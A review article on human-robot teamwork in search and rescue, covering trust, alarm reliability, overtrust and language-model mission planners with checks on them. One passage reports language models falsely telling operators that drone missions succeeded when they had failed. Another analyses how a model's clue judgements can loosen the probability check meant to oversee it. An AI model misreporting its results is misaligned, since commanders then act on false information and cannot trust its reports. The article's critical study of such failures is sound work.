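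Participants may have trusted the human navigator simply because they had met, rather than because of a general suspicion of robots. Before the experiment, the participants and the disguised researcher had introduced themselves and planned an imaginary picnic together to get to know one another, but the robot had not taken part.

The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Spenceley and Mehta measured the synchrony between electrical rhythms in the two participants' brains and found it slightly higher at several electrodes when the navigator was a robot. At one of them, the average rose from 0.373 to 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1. Teams with more synchrony also found fewer victims, which Spenceley and Mehta take as a possible sign of wasted mental effort. They conclude that a team with a robot is fundamentally different from a team of people.

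That conclusion is too strong for the data. Five measures of synchrony at each of 32 electrodes give 160 possible comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual significance test by chance. Spenceley and Mehta reported six and did not correct for the number of tests, though one electrode on the left side of the head gave a stronger result than the rest. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How do robots impact search and rescue teamwork?*, Mehta argues that researchers need to expand how they measure teamwork. The pauses support her argument better than the brain data do, and a fire service could measure them with a video camera.

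### Taking instructions from a machine

Unlike the robot navigator, which spoke only when asked, a robot that assigns tasks has to give instructions to people who may not want them. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) tested how long people would obey such a robot.

Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach called Alex gave feedback. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The coach told them to keep practising the first four times they asked, saying the fourth time that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The experiment ended at the fifth request, without a test. The researchers adapted the coach's wording from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. They measured the time between the first and fifth requests.

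| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force Academy cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a robot about six feet tall | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |

People obeyed the human coach at least twice as long as they obeyed any robot. The robots' size and resemblance to a person made no clear difference. Cadets, who live under a chain of command, were about as compliant with robots as civilians were. Participants stayed accurate after the robot told them to continue, although some talked back to it in strong language.

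The experiment had no group without a coach, so part of the ten minutes may reflect people's own wish to practise, or their sense that the experimenter expected it. Continuing a dull task is also very different from entering a damaged building. Still, many participants in Haring and colleagues' experiment had decided they were finished and carried on because a machine told them to, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a person's formal right to refuse. Rescuers who trust a robot too much would have a further reason to comply.

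When software guides operators, suggestions may work at least as well as forced changes. In *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, 48 people worked in pairs to run 24 simulated rescue robots, either sharing all of them or taking half each. When an operator spent too long on one robot, the software either suggested moving to another or forced the change. Overall, this guidance neither improved nor harmed performance, but suggestions reduced the average time to complete a task in pairs that split the robots.

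### Should a robot coordinate the rescue?

The main argument for a robot coordinator is speed. An incident commander with six drones and four ground parties has many possible assignments to compare, and each new heat detection changes them. Software can redo the comparison in seconds. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment by Roncone, Mangin and Scassellati in which a team finished 10 percent sooner when a robot assigned the tasks than when a person did. They add that a person who both assigns and carries out tasks may be overburdened.

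Local knowledge is harder to include in the calculation. A map may show a path that the party leader can see has been washed away by last week's rain. The leader can report this, but typing it into a tablet on a steep slope takes time, and the software may not have a category for it. A human coordinator can act on a spoken report, even one as vague as "I don't like the look of this".

Accountability is a problem even when the software has good information. Its assignments depend on values such as the penalty it gives to using a rescuer. If that penalty reflects the rescuer's time but not the danger of the slope, the software will consistently send people onto steep ground too readily. Whoever chose the number, perhaps a programmer two years earlier, has in effect given part of the order. The incident commander still has to answer for that order, and can't do so properly without knowing the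 number.

These objections are much weaker for drones than for people, so the coordinator can reasonably redirect drones without asking. For rescuers, the coordinator could propose an assignment with reasons, and the party would move only after the commander approved the assignment and the party's leader accepted it. Silence would count as a refusal, unlike in the earlier example, where a drone decides for itself after 50 seconds.

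Warnings should be treated differently. If a drone detects that the slope above the party is moving, waiting for the commander's approval could be fatal, so the drone should be able to tell people to get out at once. A false warning does harm too, particularly if the rescuers have already reached the hiker and have to leave him. But the party's leader can see the slope and overrule the warning, provided everyone agreed before setting out that the leader could do so.

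## False alarms, missed targets and misplaced trust

Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a drone warns a party about a moving slope or marks a warm patch as a person. Detection software usually scores each image for how closely something in it resembles a person, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, where the software fails to report a real target, but increases false alarms, where it reports a target that is not there. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error together requires better software or better images.

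### Two pictures in ten thousand

Suppose the drones looking for the missing hiker take 10,000 images, and he appears in two of them. The software detects him in 90 percent of the images that show him, and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of those that don't. On average, that gives

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alerts
- 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts

The chance that an alert is real is 1.8 / 101.8, or about 1 in 57, even though the software classifies about 99 percent of the images correctly. The cause is the low base rate, meaning that few of the images show a person. If half the images showed a person, 99 percent of the same software's alerts would be real.

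The table shows the effects of other thresholds, assuming that the scores of empty images and the scores of images with the man follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.28% | 1.6 | 28 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 100 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 1.9 | 248 |
| 99% | 10% | 2.0 | 1,000 |

Raising detection from 95 to 99 percent adds about 750 false alerts and, on average, less than a tenth of a true one. At the top of the table, the list of alerts is short, but there is at least a one in four chance that the man isn't on it.

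Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) write in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers generally prefer a low alert threshold, which produces many false alerts. This makes sense in a search for a lost person. If missing the person is 1,000 times as bad as wasting one check, any alert with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is worth checking.

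Having a person examine every image is also much slower. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, report that Croatian mountain rescuers need 5 to 45 seconds to examine one drone image. At that pace, one person would need 14 to 125 hours to check 10,000 images, but at most about 76 minutes to check only the 102 alerts.

A search in south-eastern Poland in June 2021 had a similar ratio of false alerts to real ones. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease had been missing overnight, and foot patrols, a dog and a thermal camera had not found him. Software then marked 81 places in 782 drone photographs. One of them was the man, and rescuers reached him alive. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) reports checking times that total just over six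 minutes, or less than five seconds per place, although the analyst broke off for some hours before opening the right one. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company that sells the software, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat, but the counts are useful. Eighty false alerts are a small burden if the display lets the analyst dismiss each one quickly.

This arithmetic holds only if the operator checks the fifty-seventh alert as carefully as the first. If, after dozens of false alarms from rocks and logs, the operator dismisses one real sighting in five, the team detects only 72 percent of targets, even though the software still detects 90 percent.

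### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

An operator can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which is called compliance, and by relaxing when it is silent, which is called reliance. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because the operator stops hurrying to look. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because the operator goes back to watching everything and has less attention left for other work.

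Dixon and Wickens tested this idea in two experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. More false alarms made them worse at handling real faults, while more misses made them somewhat worse at their other tasks. In a follow-up study, Wickens and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements.

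In the follow-up, 39 student pilots flew to assigned targets and reported on them, looked for small camouflaged targets on the way, and watched gauges that showed ten system failures during the experiment. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

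| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Camouflaged targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds for pilots with the other two alarms. They then took several more seconds to check that the alert was real. They caught fewer than half of the failures, although their alarm flagged nine out of ten.

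Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked promptly when it sounded, but they didn't rely on it to catch every problem. When it was silent, the share of their gaze on the gauges was three times that of pilots with the perfect alarm, and they looked less at the camera picture. They also found fewer camouflaged targets, which fits this pattern, but the drop was not statistically significant, with only about ten pilots in each group.

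The two effects overlap. Pilots whose alarm system was prone to false alarms also kept watching the gauges nearly as much as pilots with no alarm, even though the system rarely missed a problem. False alarms therefore seem to do more harm than the simple theory predicts, because they slow people's responses without freeing them from watching the gauges.

### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

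Both imperfect alarms left busy pilots worse off than no alarm. In an earlier review, Wickens and Dixon had estimated that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls to about 70 percent. People often quote this figure, but it is hard to apply to a search because it depends on how reliability is counted.

The two poor alarms in the experiment had a reliability of 60 percent, calculated by comparing four errors with ten failures. This calculation excluded the long periods when the alarm was correctly silent. If it included them, software that never raises an alert would be 99.98 percent reliable in the hiker example, because it would be wrong only about the two images that matter. If only alerts counted, the Polish software was right once in 81 times, but it still found the man.

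The same aid can also help or harm depending on what else the person is doing. In the quiet periods, every group caught every failure, but pilots with the 60 percent alarms responded in about three seconds, while those with no alarm took seven. The Polish analyst likewise had no drone to fly while checking pictures on a laptop after the flights. An operator who has to open the same 81 alerts while steering past a cliff might well be better off without them.

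A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of error an alarm makes. Both poor alarms scored 60 percent, but one slowed operators' responses to alerts and the other drew their attention away from the ground. A team choosing software for the hiker search would learn more from the detection rate, the number of false alerts per hour, and a trial in which the operator also has to answer the radio.

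### Long watches

These problems are worse in surveillance because targets are rare. Suppose software checks one image per second from a camera pointed at a fence, and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 10,000 images. It will produce about nine false alarms a day, or 260 a month. If one intruder comes each month and the software detects 90 percent of them, it will miss about one every ten months.

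A guard who works there for half a year will probably conclude that alerts are false and that silence is safe. Expecting false alerts slows the guard's response to the one real alert. Trusting silence leads to complacency, in which a person stops checking a system because it has usually worked. A missed intruder may never be discovered, so the guard has little chance to learn that silence isn't always safe.

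Having people watch the screen without software does not solve the problem, because vigilance, the ability to keep looking for a rare event, declines over time. Gotovac and colleagues expect searchers to become less attentive and miss more over the hundreds of images in a real mission. How much vigilance declines when someone supervises several drones is harder to predict from laboratory tests. Wohleber (2019), who ran a simulation with 131 participants for *Vigilance and Automation*, points out that such operators keep switching between subtasks with help from automation, unlike participants in a standard vigilance test.

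When drones patrol a site for weeks, each shift also hands them over to the next. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), who have worked with security staff at a power plant, argue in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* that the incoming shift needs to see what the system has been doing and which problems remain unresolved. For example, if the day guard has dismissed nine alerts at one gate, the night guard should know about them before dismissing the tenth.

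### What a label does to the rest of the picture

Merritt and colleagues also warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but encourage attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing and loses the overall view. Their position paper includes no measurements, but Gotovac and colleagues measured a very similar effect in drone images.

People posed as casualties among bushes and heaps of stones in the dry, rocky country of the Mediterranean coast. Each of 48 searchers then examined four sets of 40 to 50 photographs, two with the software's marks and two without. Three to five photographs in each set contained people.

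| | Share of people found | Share of reports that were right | Time per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 90% | Many false alarms | Not comparable |
| Searchers with its marks | 72% | 46% | 1,110 s |
| Searchers without marks | 66% | 53% | 1,495 s |

The software's marks saved about a quarter of the time. They slightly raised the share of people found but also led to more false reports. The paper's conclusion says the marks improved both measures, but its results contradict this. More surprising is the gap between the performance of the software and that of its users, who must have overlooked or rejected many correct marks.

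The average also obscures a large loss in one set of images. The software's marks raised the searchers' detection rate from 54 to 72 percent in the Popovo polje set, where the software missed only one person, but lowered it from 76 to 63 percent in the Stolac set, where the software did worst. In one photograph, the software marked somebody but missed another man. Only 19 percent of searchers found him with the marks, compared with 44 percent without them. Gotovac and colleagues suggest that searchers looked mostly at the marks and neglected the rest of the image.

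This applies to the search for the hiker, in which software suggests what each warm patch is while the operator watches the whole picture. The operator is meant to catch what the software misses, but the software's marks make the operator less likely to do so.

The experiment probably makes searching look easier than it is. Nearly one photograph in ten had a person in it, so searchers regularly had someone to find. In 2020, Croatian rescuers spent ten days searching for a missing Polish man, collecting more than 2,000 images a day, and never found him.

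### A red helmet on Monviso

Software can nevertheless find someone searchers have missed. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon, disappeared in September 2024 while climbing alone on Monviso, a 3,841-metre mountain in the Italian Alps. Rescuers searched with helicopters, drones and dogs until snow stopped them in October. On 29 July 2025, Italy's mountain rescue corps returned with two drones and took 2,600 photographs of the north face in five hours. Software analysed them in an afternoon and marked a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet of Ivaldo, who was found dead (ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*).

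People did most of the other work. They had narrowed the search to 183 hectares using data from the hiker's phone, flown the drones and spent a year and a half improving the software. People then had to decide which of the suspicious spots listed by the software to pursue. According to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, the team waited out rain and fog, got up at 4 a.m. to reach a viewpoint over the gully, and flew a drone in to see whether the red pixels were a helmet. They sent photographs and measurements to the coordination centre, which dispatched a fire brigade helicopter to recover the body.

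Both outlets report that people would have needed weeks or months to examine the photographs, which seems too long. At the Croatian rate of 5 to 45 seconds an image, one person would need between 4 and 33 hours, and ten volunteers could finish in an evening. Alpine images may take longer, but it probably mattered at least as much that the drones could reach ground too dangerous for searchers as that the software was fast.

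The comparison between people and software wasn't fair either, because the 2024 searchers faced heavy rain, strong winds and eventually snow. A red helmet on grey rock is also a good target for software that looks for unusual colours. The case shows that the method can work, but we can't tell from one success how often it would miss someone in a grey jacket.

### Following a faulty robot

A searcher who trusts software too much may overlook someone who needs rescue, while a person who follows a robot out of a burning building risks their own life. Robinette and colleagues (2016) simulated the choice of whether to follow a robot in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*.

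A robot first led each participant to a room, and half of them saw it do this badly. In a few cases it stopped and a researcher explained that it had broken down. Once the participant was in the room with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to a door at the back of the building instead of the one they had come in by, which had exit signs. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had just proved unreliable, but all 26 participants followed it.

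A sample of 26 can't show that everyone would follow the robot. If one person in ten would refuse, a group of 26 would still contain no refusals about 6 percent of the time. The researchers also had doubts about what the result meant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. Participants may not have felt in danger, or may have followed out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Many were young students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

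Computerworld (2016) reports that when the researchers removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made errors earlier. In the emergency, only a mistake during the evacuation itself deterred people, and even then some followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Other people may influence evacuees more than a robot does. Participants in a simulation from *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) could follow the robot or join groups running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. The 2016 participants had no crowd to follow. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, still treats overtrust as established but acknowledges that the earlier work left many possible influences unexplored.

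People who had seen the robot fail minutes earlier did not become more careful when it mattered. It is worthwhile for rescue teams to show operators a drone's mistakes in training, but operators still need a sign of trouble when they make a decision.

### What the remedies achieve

An obvious remedy is to have the machine explain its decisions. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested explanations with 78 online workers and seven people experienced with drones. The participants watched 90-second recordings of a screen for supervising several drones, some of which were wrong about what they had seen.

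In two of the recordings, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. Of the online workers who saw only a short note of each drone's event and response, 64 percent understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 percent of those who also saw a box with details and video frames. The groups were small, with 78 workers spread over five recordings, but the most common complaint, that things happened too fast, is consistent with this result.

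Explanations did little to expose errors. In another recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the machine's mistakes. That may be true, but every recording included some explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from people's general tendency to believe the machine.

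Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants complied twice as often with a route planner's advice to redirect a drone when they saw the reason for it. With the reason shown, their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner. This helps if the planner is usually right, but a persuasive reason for bad advice makes matters worse. A trial of explanations should therefore count how often people reject bad advice as well as how often they accept good advice.

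To save space, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's interface showed details only when the machine's confidence was low. This is a serious weakness, because software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In the recording with short notes, the false report of mist was treated as high-confidence, so viewers got no details that might have exposed the error. The study compared amounts of detail and did not test whether showing a confidence figure helps people judge better.

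Such a confidence figure must also account for the base rate. If half of the software's training images contained people, a label reading "90 percent person" may be far too high for a canyon where only 1 alert in 57 is real. An operator who sees that label on rock after rock will soon learn to ignore it. It would be more honest to show how often alerts with similar scores have been real in similar terrain.

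Search drones take overlapping photographs, so the same rock can raise several alerts. The Polish software grouped its detections by location and listed the photographs under each place. The missing man appeared in three photographs, so the analyst had one entry to check instead of three. Niedzielski and colleagues had no comparison without grouping, so its effect on the six-minute total is unknown.

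A stricter filter would raise an alert only if the software detects a person in at least two of three photographs of the same spot. With 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms per photograph, and independent errors, detection per spot would rise to 97 percent and false alarms would fall to 0.03 percent. Real errors are not independent, since a man-shaped rock looks like a man in all three photographs, and a man under a bush may be visible in only one. Niedzielski and colleagues used a looser rule, counting a person as detected if the software found them in any photograph. The software found 67 of 70 people this way in their tests, but this kind of rule produces more false alerts.

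Using the software as an independent second reader may be the most promising remedy, though it is the least tested. In the Croatian experiment, searchers saw the software's marks from the start, so the two were never independent. A searcher could instead examine the images without marks while the software examines them separately, and the team could follow up anything that either finds. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 0.34 × 0.10, or 3.4 percent, of the people. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because someone hidden in shadow is hard for both to detect.

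Some evidence suggests that software and human searchers miss different people. The software missed one man whom 44 percent of unaided searchers found, but detected another person, dressed to blend into the background, whom only 12 percent found. However, searching independently of the software takes as long as searching unaided, and somebody must still judge the software's alerts afterwards. In the Croatian experiment, half of the searchers overlooked one correctly marked person at the very edge of a photograph. The Polish display made this less likely by listing every detection and showing it enlarged. Requiring a yes or no for each entry would reduce the risk further, since the analyst could still reject a correct detection by mistake but could not overlook it.

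## Language models as mission planners and the checks placed on them

Detection software can mark a hat beside a stream, but it can't connect it to the similar hat the missing hiker wore and infer that the hiker may have walked downstream. A foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model adapted to many tasks, can at least attempt that inference. Developers now use language models, and vision-language models that also take images, to interpret clues, propose where to search next and assign drones. The model then helps choose where to search, a decision the incident commander made alone in the earlier example.

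The usual flight safeguards don't catch mistakes in that choice. They keep drones inside a safety envelope, a set of hard limits such as a minimum height, a map boundary and a battery reserve. A plan can stay within all of those limits and still send the drones to the wrong canyon for the last hour of daylight.

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) ordered language models to fly a drone far outside its permitted zone in 110 simulated trials. The models declined 48 times, and a boundary check in the control software blocked the other 62 attempts, so no drone left the zone. But 123 of the study's 1,037 scored trials failed, and in 62 of those failures the model reported success to the operator. One model reported the mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the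 launch point.

A false report of success can do harm in a search. In the canyon example, a drone pass that found nothing lowered the chance that the hiker was there from 60 to 23 percent. If the drone never flew that pass, despite the report, the chance is still 60 percent, and the commander moves on without good reason.

### How well models reason about a search

Models can be inconsistent even about a single clue. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model was given a report of a missing cyclist on a red bike and a picture of a damaged blue and black bike. When asked the same question twice, the model ruled out the bike in one answer because it didn't match the description, but called it relevant in the other because the damage suggested an accident.

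Whole searches are much harder. *ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 simulated tasks based on 12 rescue cases in Chinese mountains, desert and coast. The drone gets a description of the missing person's last known movements and has to find clues, such as a tent or a backpack, and then the victims. The best system, which combined a vision-language model with a three-dimensional map and a method for choosing movements, located 13.9 percent of the victims overall and 27.8 percent on the easiest tasks.

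A model that controlled the drone directly found 3.5 percent, barely more than the 2.7 percent for random movement. An old exploration method that uses no language model and heads for the edge of the ground it has already mapped found 8.2 percent. The model therefore seems to need other software to be of much use. The best system also did worse than random movement on a score that took time into account, partly because it had no way to judge when it had searched enough, which people find hard too.

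The systems in this test used Qwen3.5-Plus, and stronger models have appeared since. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guess where searchers had found 65 real missing hikers. In the cases tied to a prominent feature, the guesses were off by about 2.4 to 3.1 kilometres on average. Prompts about how lost people behave improved the guesses only in those cases. A circle with a radius of 2.4 kilometres covers 18 square kilometres, so such a guess might help start a search but would leave most of the searching to be done.

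### From a photograph to a plan

A group at the University of Notre Dame has described in most detail how to use a model's suggestions without simply trusting them. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, start from a photograph in which a drone's detection software has found a possible clue. The photograph then passes through four stages, each of which uses a general-purpose model:

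1. The model describes the object, where it lies and its condition.
2. It compares this description with that of the missing person, rates the clue's relevance from "none" to "very high", and gives a reason.
3. It receives the names of the pieces of terrain under, beside and near the clue, and lists the ones to search in order of priority.
4. It gives the task to the drone that found the clue, adds it to a shared list for all the drones, or refers it to the operator.

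From the second stage on, the software also adds as many as five pieces of written search advice to each prompt. The process took an average of 12 seconds per clue. If the plan goes to the operator, the drone continues its current task in the meantime, which is a sensible default when nobody answers.

An error in one stage can pass into the next. In the paper's example, the first stage describes a pair of broken glasses on a rock. The second stage rates them as highly relevant to a missing man who wears glasses, partly because they "were found beside a dirt path". The description it received mentions no path. The printed example may be shortened, but an invented detail of this kind could send searchers along a trail.

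Asking the model to criticise its own plan may not help, because it may repeat its mistake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues therefore add a cognition envelope, a separate layer that compares the model's decision with outside evidence before the drones may act on it. One part checks how much time and battery power the plan would use. The more difficult part checks whether the missing person could plausibly be in the proposed search area.

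### Where a lost person could have walked

Predicting where a lost person has gone is hard because their movements depend on their state of mind as well as the terrain. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) lists several approaches, including rings around a starting point, simulated walkers, and maps that combine terrain, weather and the person's profile.

The Notre Dame map divides the ground into small cells and gives each one two scores. Reachability, R, depends on how long the person would need to walk there from the last known point. The software finds the quickest route across the grid, using walking speeds for each kind of terrain and adjusting them for slope, water, age, fitness and weather. Cells within reach in the time since the last sighting get a high score, and the score falls gradually beyond that. Affinity, A, measures how strongly nearby features such as trails,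 shorelines and buildings attract lost people of that type. The chance that the person is in cell c is then proportional to

R(c) × A(c)

When the scores are multiplied, a cell must score well on both, so a popular trail across an impassable river gets almost nothing. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) instead takes a weighted average of several maps, based on distance from the last known location, distance from tracks and the direction of the person's destination. Its cells are 30 metres across, about what the camera covers from a height of 80 metres. With an average, the trail across the river would keep some of its score. This wastes effort if the river is impassable, but it is safer if the hiker found a bridge that isn't on the map.

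The reachability score also depends on assumptions that can easily be wrong. In one of the Notre Dame test cases, a 16-year-old boy was last seen arriving at a church on a bicycle. If he rode away again, a map based on walking speeds would place him too close to the church.

### Accept, alert or reject

The planner proposes named areas, such as a stretch of shoreline, rather than single cells. For each area, the software averages the chance across the unsearched cells, then scales the averages so that they add up to 1. The scaled average is the area's score, q. Averaging prevents a large forest from outranking a short shoreline just because it is larger.

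The check then compares the proposed area with the others in two ways. The percentile rank, r, runs from 1 for the highest-scoring area to 0 for the lowest. The ratio to the top area is

ρ = q(proposed area) / q(top area)

Both are useful because an area can rank second and still be far less likely than the first.

How strict the check is depends on how uncertain the map is, which the software measures by normalised entropy. For K areas,

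H = −(1 / log K) × Σ q log q

where the sum covers all the areas. H is 0 if one area has all the probability and 1 if all of them are equally likely. Each threshold moves between a strict value and a loose one:

threshold = strict value + H × (loose value − strict value)

The system accepts a plan if both r and ρ reach their "accept" thresholds. Otherwise, it alerts a person if either reaches its lower "alert" threshold and rejects the plan if neither does.

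Suppose the map for the missing hiker has five areas, with the scores in the table. Then H is 0.88, so the map is rather uncertain. Suppose also that acceptance requires a rank of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.8 under the strict values, and a rank of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.5 under the loose ones. An alert requires a rank of 0.7 or a ratio of 0.5 under the strict values, and a rank of 0.4 or a ratio of 0.2 under the loose ones. At this level of uncertainty, acceptance requires a rank of 0.64 and a ratio of 0.54, and an alert requires a rank of 0.44 or a ratio of 0.24.

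| Proposed area | Score q | Rank r | Ratio ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon trail | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accept |
| Stream | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Accept |
| Boulder slope | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Alert |
| Plateau | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Alert |
| Cliff ledges | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | Reject |

If the trail scored 0.80, the stream 0.10, and the remaining areas 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the stream would still rank second, but its ratio would be only 0.13. H would fall to 0.46 and the thresholds would rise. The system would then refer a plan to search the stream to a person.

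Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues write that greater uncertainty involves people more often, because more plans reach the alert threshold. But the formula also lowers the accept threshold, so some plans that would have gone to a person now go ahead without one. Under the strict values, the plan in the table to search the stream would have produced an alert.

The same choice is explicit in the group's 2025 design. A drone needs approval to switch away from a search strategy that clearly leads, but only has to notify the operator when it switches among several that are about equally likely. This is defensible because a wrong choice between near-equals does little harm on average. But a commander who knows something that isn't on the map, such as that the hiker always camps near water, can help most when the map gives no strategy a clear lead.

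### What 350 tests measured

The Notre Dame group tested the system on ten written cases from five US regions. Five were based on real searches, with invented details filling gaps in the reports, and three team members who had not built the system wrote them. Each case had seven versions, which varied the weather, the state of the drones or the clue, which could be blurred, irrelevant or far from the last known point. The group ran each version with five different times since the last sighting, for a total of 350 tests.

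The model accepted 47 of 50 relevant clues and rejected all ten irrelevant ones. A bird hid one of the clues it missed, and in another case it failed to identify that smoke above the trees could have come from the missing hiker's campfire. The operator can still look through the rejected clues and may catch what the model missed.

These figures come from 60 judgements, because the time since the last sighting doesn't change what a photograph shows. Ten correct rejections are too few to show that the model rarely accepts irrelevant clues. A model that wrongly accepted one in ten would still reject all ten about 35 percent of the time. The irrelevant clues also seem to have been easy to reject, such as an old boot in the search for a three-year-old girl. A glove of the right colour that another hiker dropped would be a much better test.

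The researchers then ran the proposed plans through the probability check, at first without telling the map about the clue.

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known point | 26% | 30% | 44% |

(The paper gives 240 tests for the first row and 120 for the second, which makes 360 rather than 350.)

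The check clearly distinguishes between near and distant clues, but the percentages only measure how closely the model's plans match the map. Nobody established which plans would have found the person. If the distant mittens are the missing girl's, then she has been there, the map is wrong, and rejecting the plan is the worst response. Nobody reviewed the plans that the system referred to a person, so the tests can't show how well an operator would have judged them.

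Both projects used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind those of late 2026. A newer model would probably recognise the campfire smoke, though it could still propose an area that the hiker couldn't have reached. The 2025 paper gives that autumn as the target for full deployment on real drones, but the 2026 paper still lists field tests as future work.

### When the model moves the map that checks it

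The researchers also ran the check after adding each clue to the map, because a map that ignores new clues is of little use in a search. Adding a clue raises the probability around it and in places the person could easily have reached from there. Approvals increased strongly for both near and distant clues.

The increase is partly circular. The system updates the map when the model rates a clue as at least medium in relevance. The same model then proposes a search near the clue, and the proposal is more likely to pass when it is checked against the updated map. If the model has mistaken another hiker's glove for the missing man's, the mistake affects both the plan and the check on it.

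In the example, suppose the glove lies on the cliff ledges, which have a score of 0.05. Before the update, the system rejects a search there. The update then multiplies the ledges' score by ten and rescales all the scores to add up to 1. This gives the ledges 0.34 and the trail 0.28, so the ledges become the top area and the system accepts the plan. The decision changes because of the model's assessment of the glove, without any new evidence about it.

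Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn in general terms that the check may share evidence with the model and so confirm its errors. The check keeps some independence after the update, because the walking times and terrain don't come from the model. It can still catch a plan that sends drones to the wrong side of a ravine from the glove, but it is no longer good at catching a wrong judgement that the glove matters.

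A smaller update would limit the damage. In the 2025 design, a clue whose ratings are all high multiplies the weight of the strategy it supports by only 1.8, which would raise a strategy's probability from 12 percent to about 20 percent. In a simulated search for a girl near a lake, a red hat in the water made a search of the lake more likely, but not enough for the drones to change strategy by themselves. A person confirmed the change, and a drone found her on the shore.

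The team could also run the check before and after the update, and send a person any plan that passes only after it. In the example, the operator would get the photograph of the glove and only have to decide whether it could be the hiker's. This would focus human attention on the plans for which the check is no longer independent, but on a night with many distant clues the operator would have many questions to answer.

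### A person approves every plan

Other designs require a person to approve every plan. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to turn an operator's spoken instructions and marks on a map into a plan for several drones. The operator sees a short summary, the model's reasoning and the program the drones will run, and must confirm the plan before any drone flies. If the operator objects, for example because of the wind, the system makes a new plan that accounts for the objection.

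Ten drone operators tried four arrangements in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and a third relayed radio signals. A single collision, lost link or flight into a dangerous wind zone counted as failure of the whole mission.

| Arrangement | Missions that succeeded | Survivors found | Average time |
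|---|---|---|---|
| Operators wrote the program by hand | 87% | 93% | 1,295 s |
| Basic model without search knowledge or examples | 11% | 69% | 393 s |
| Full system, no approval | 62% | 80% | 387 s |
| Full system, operator approved the plan | 94% | 95% | 463 s |

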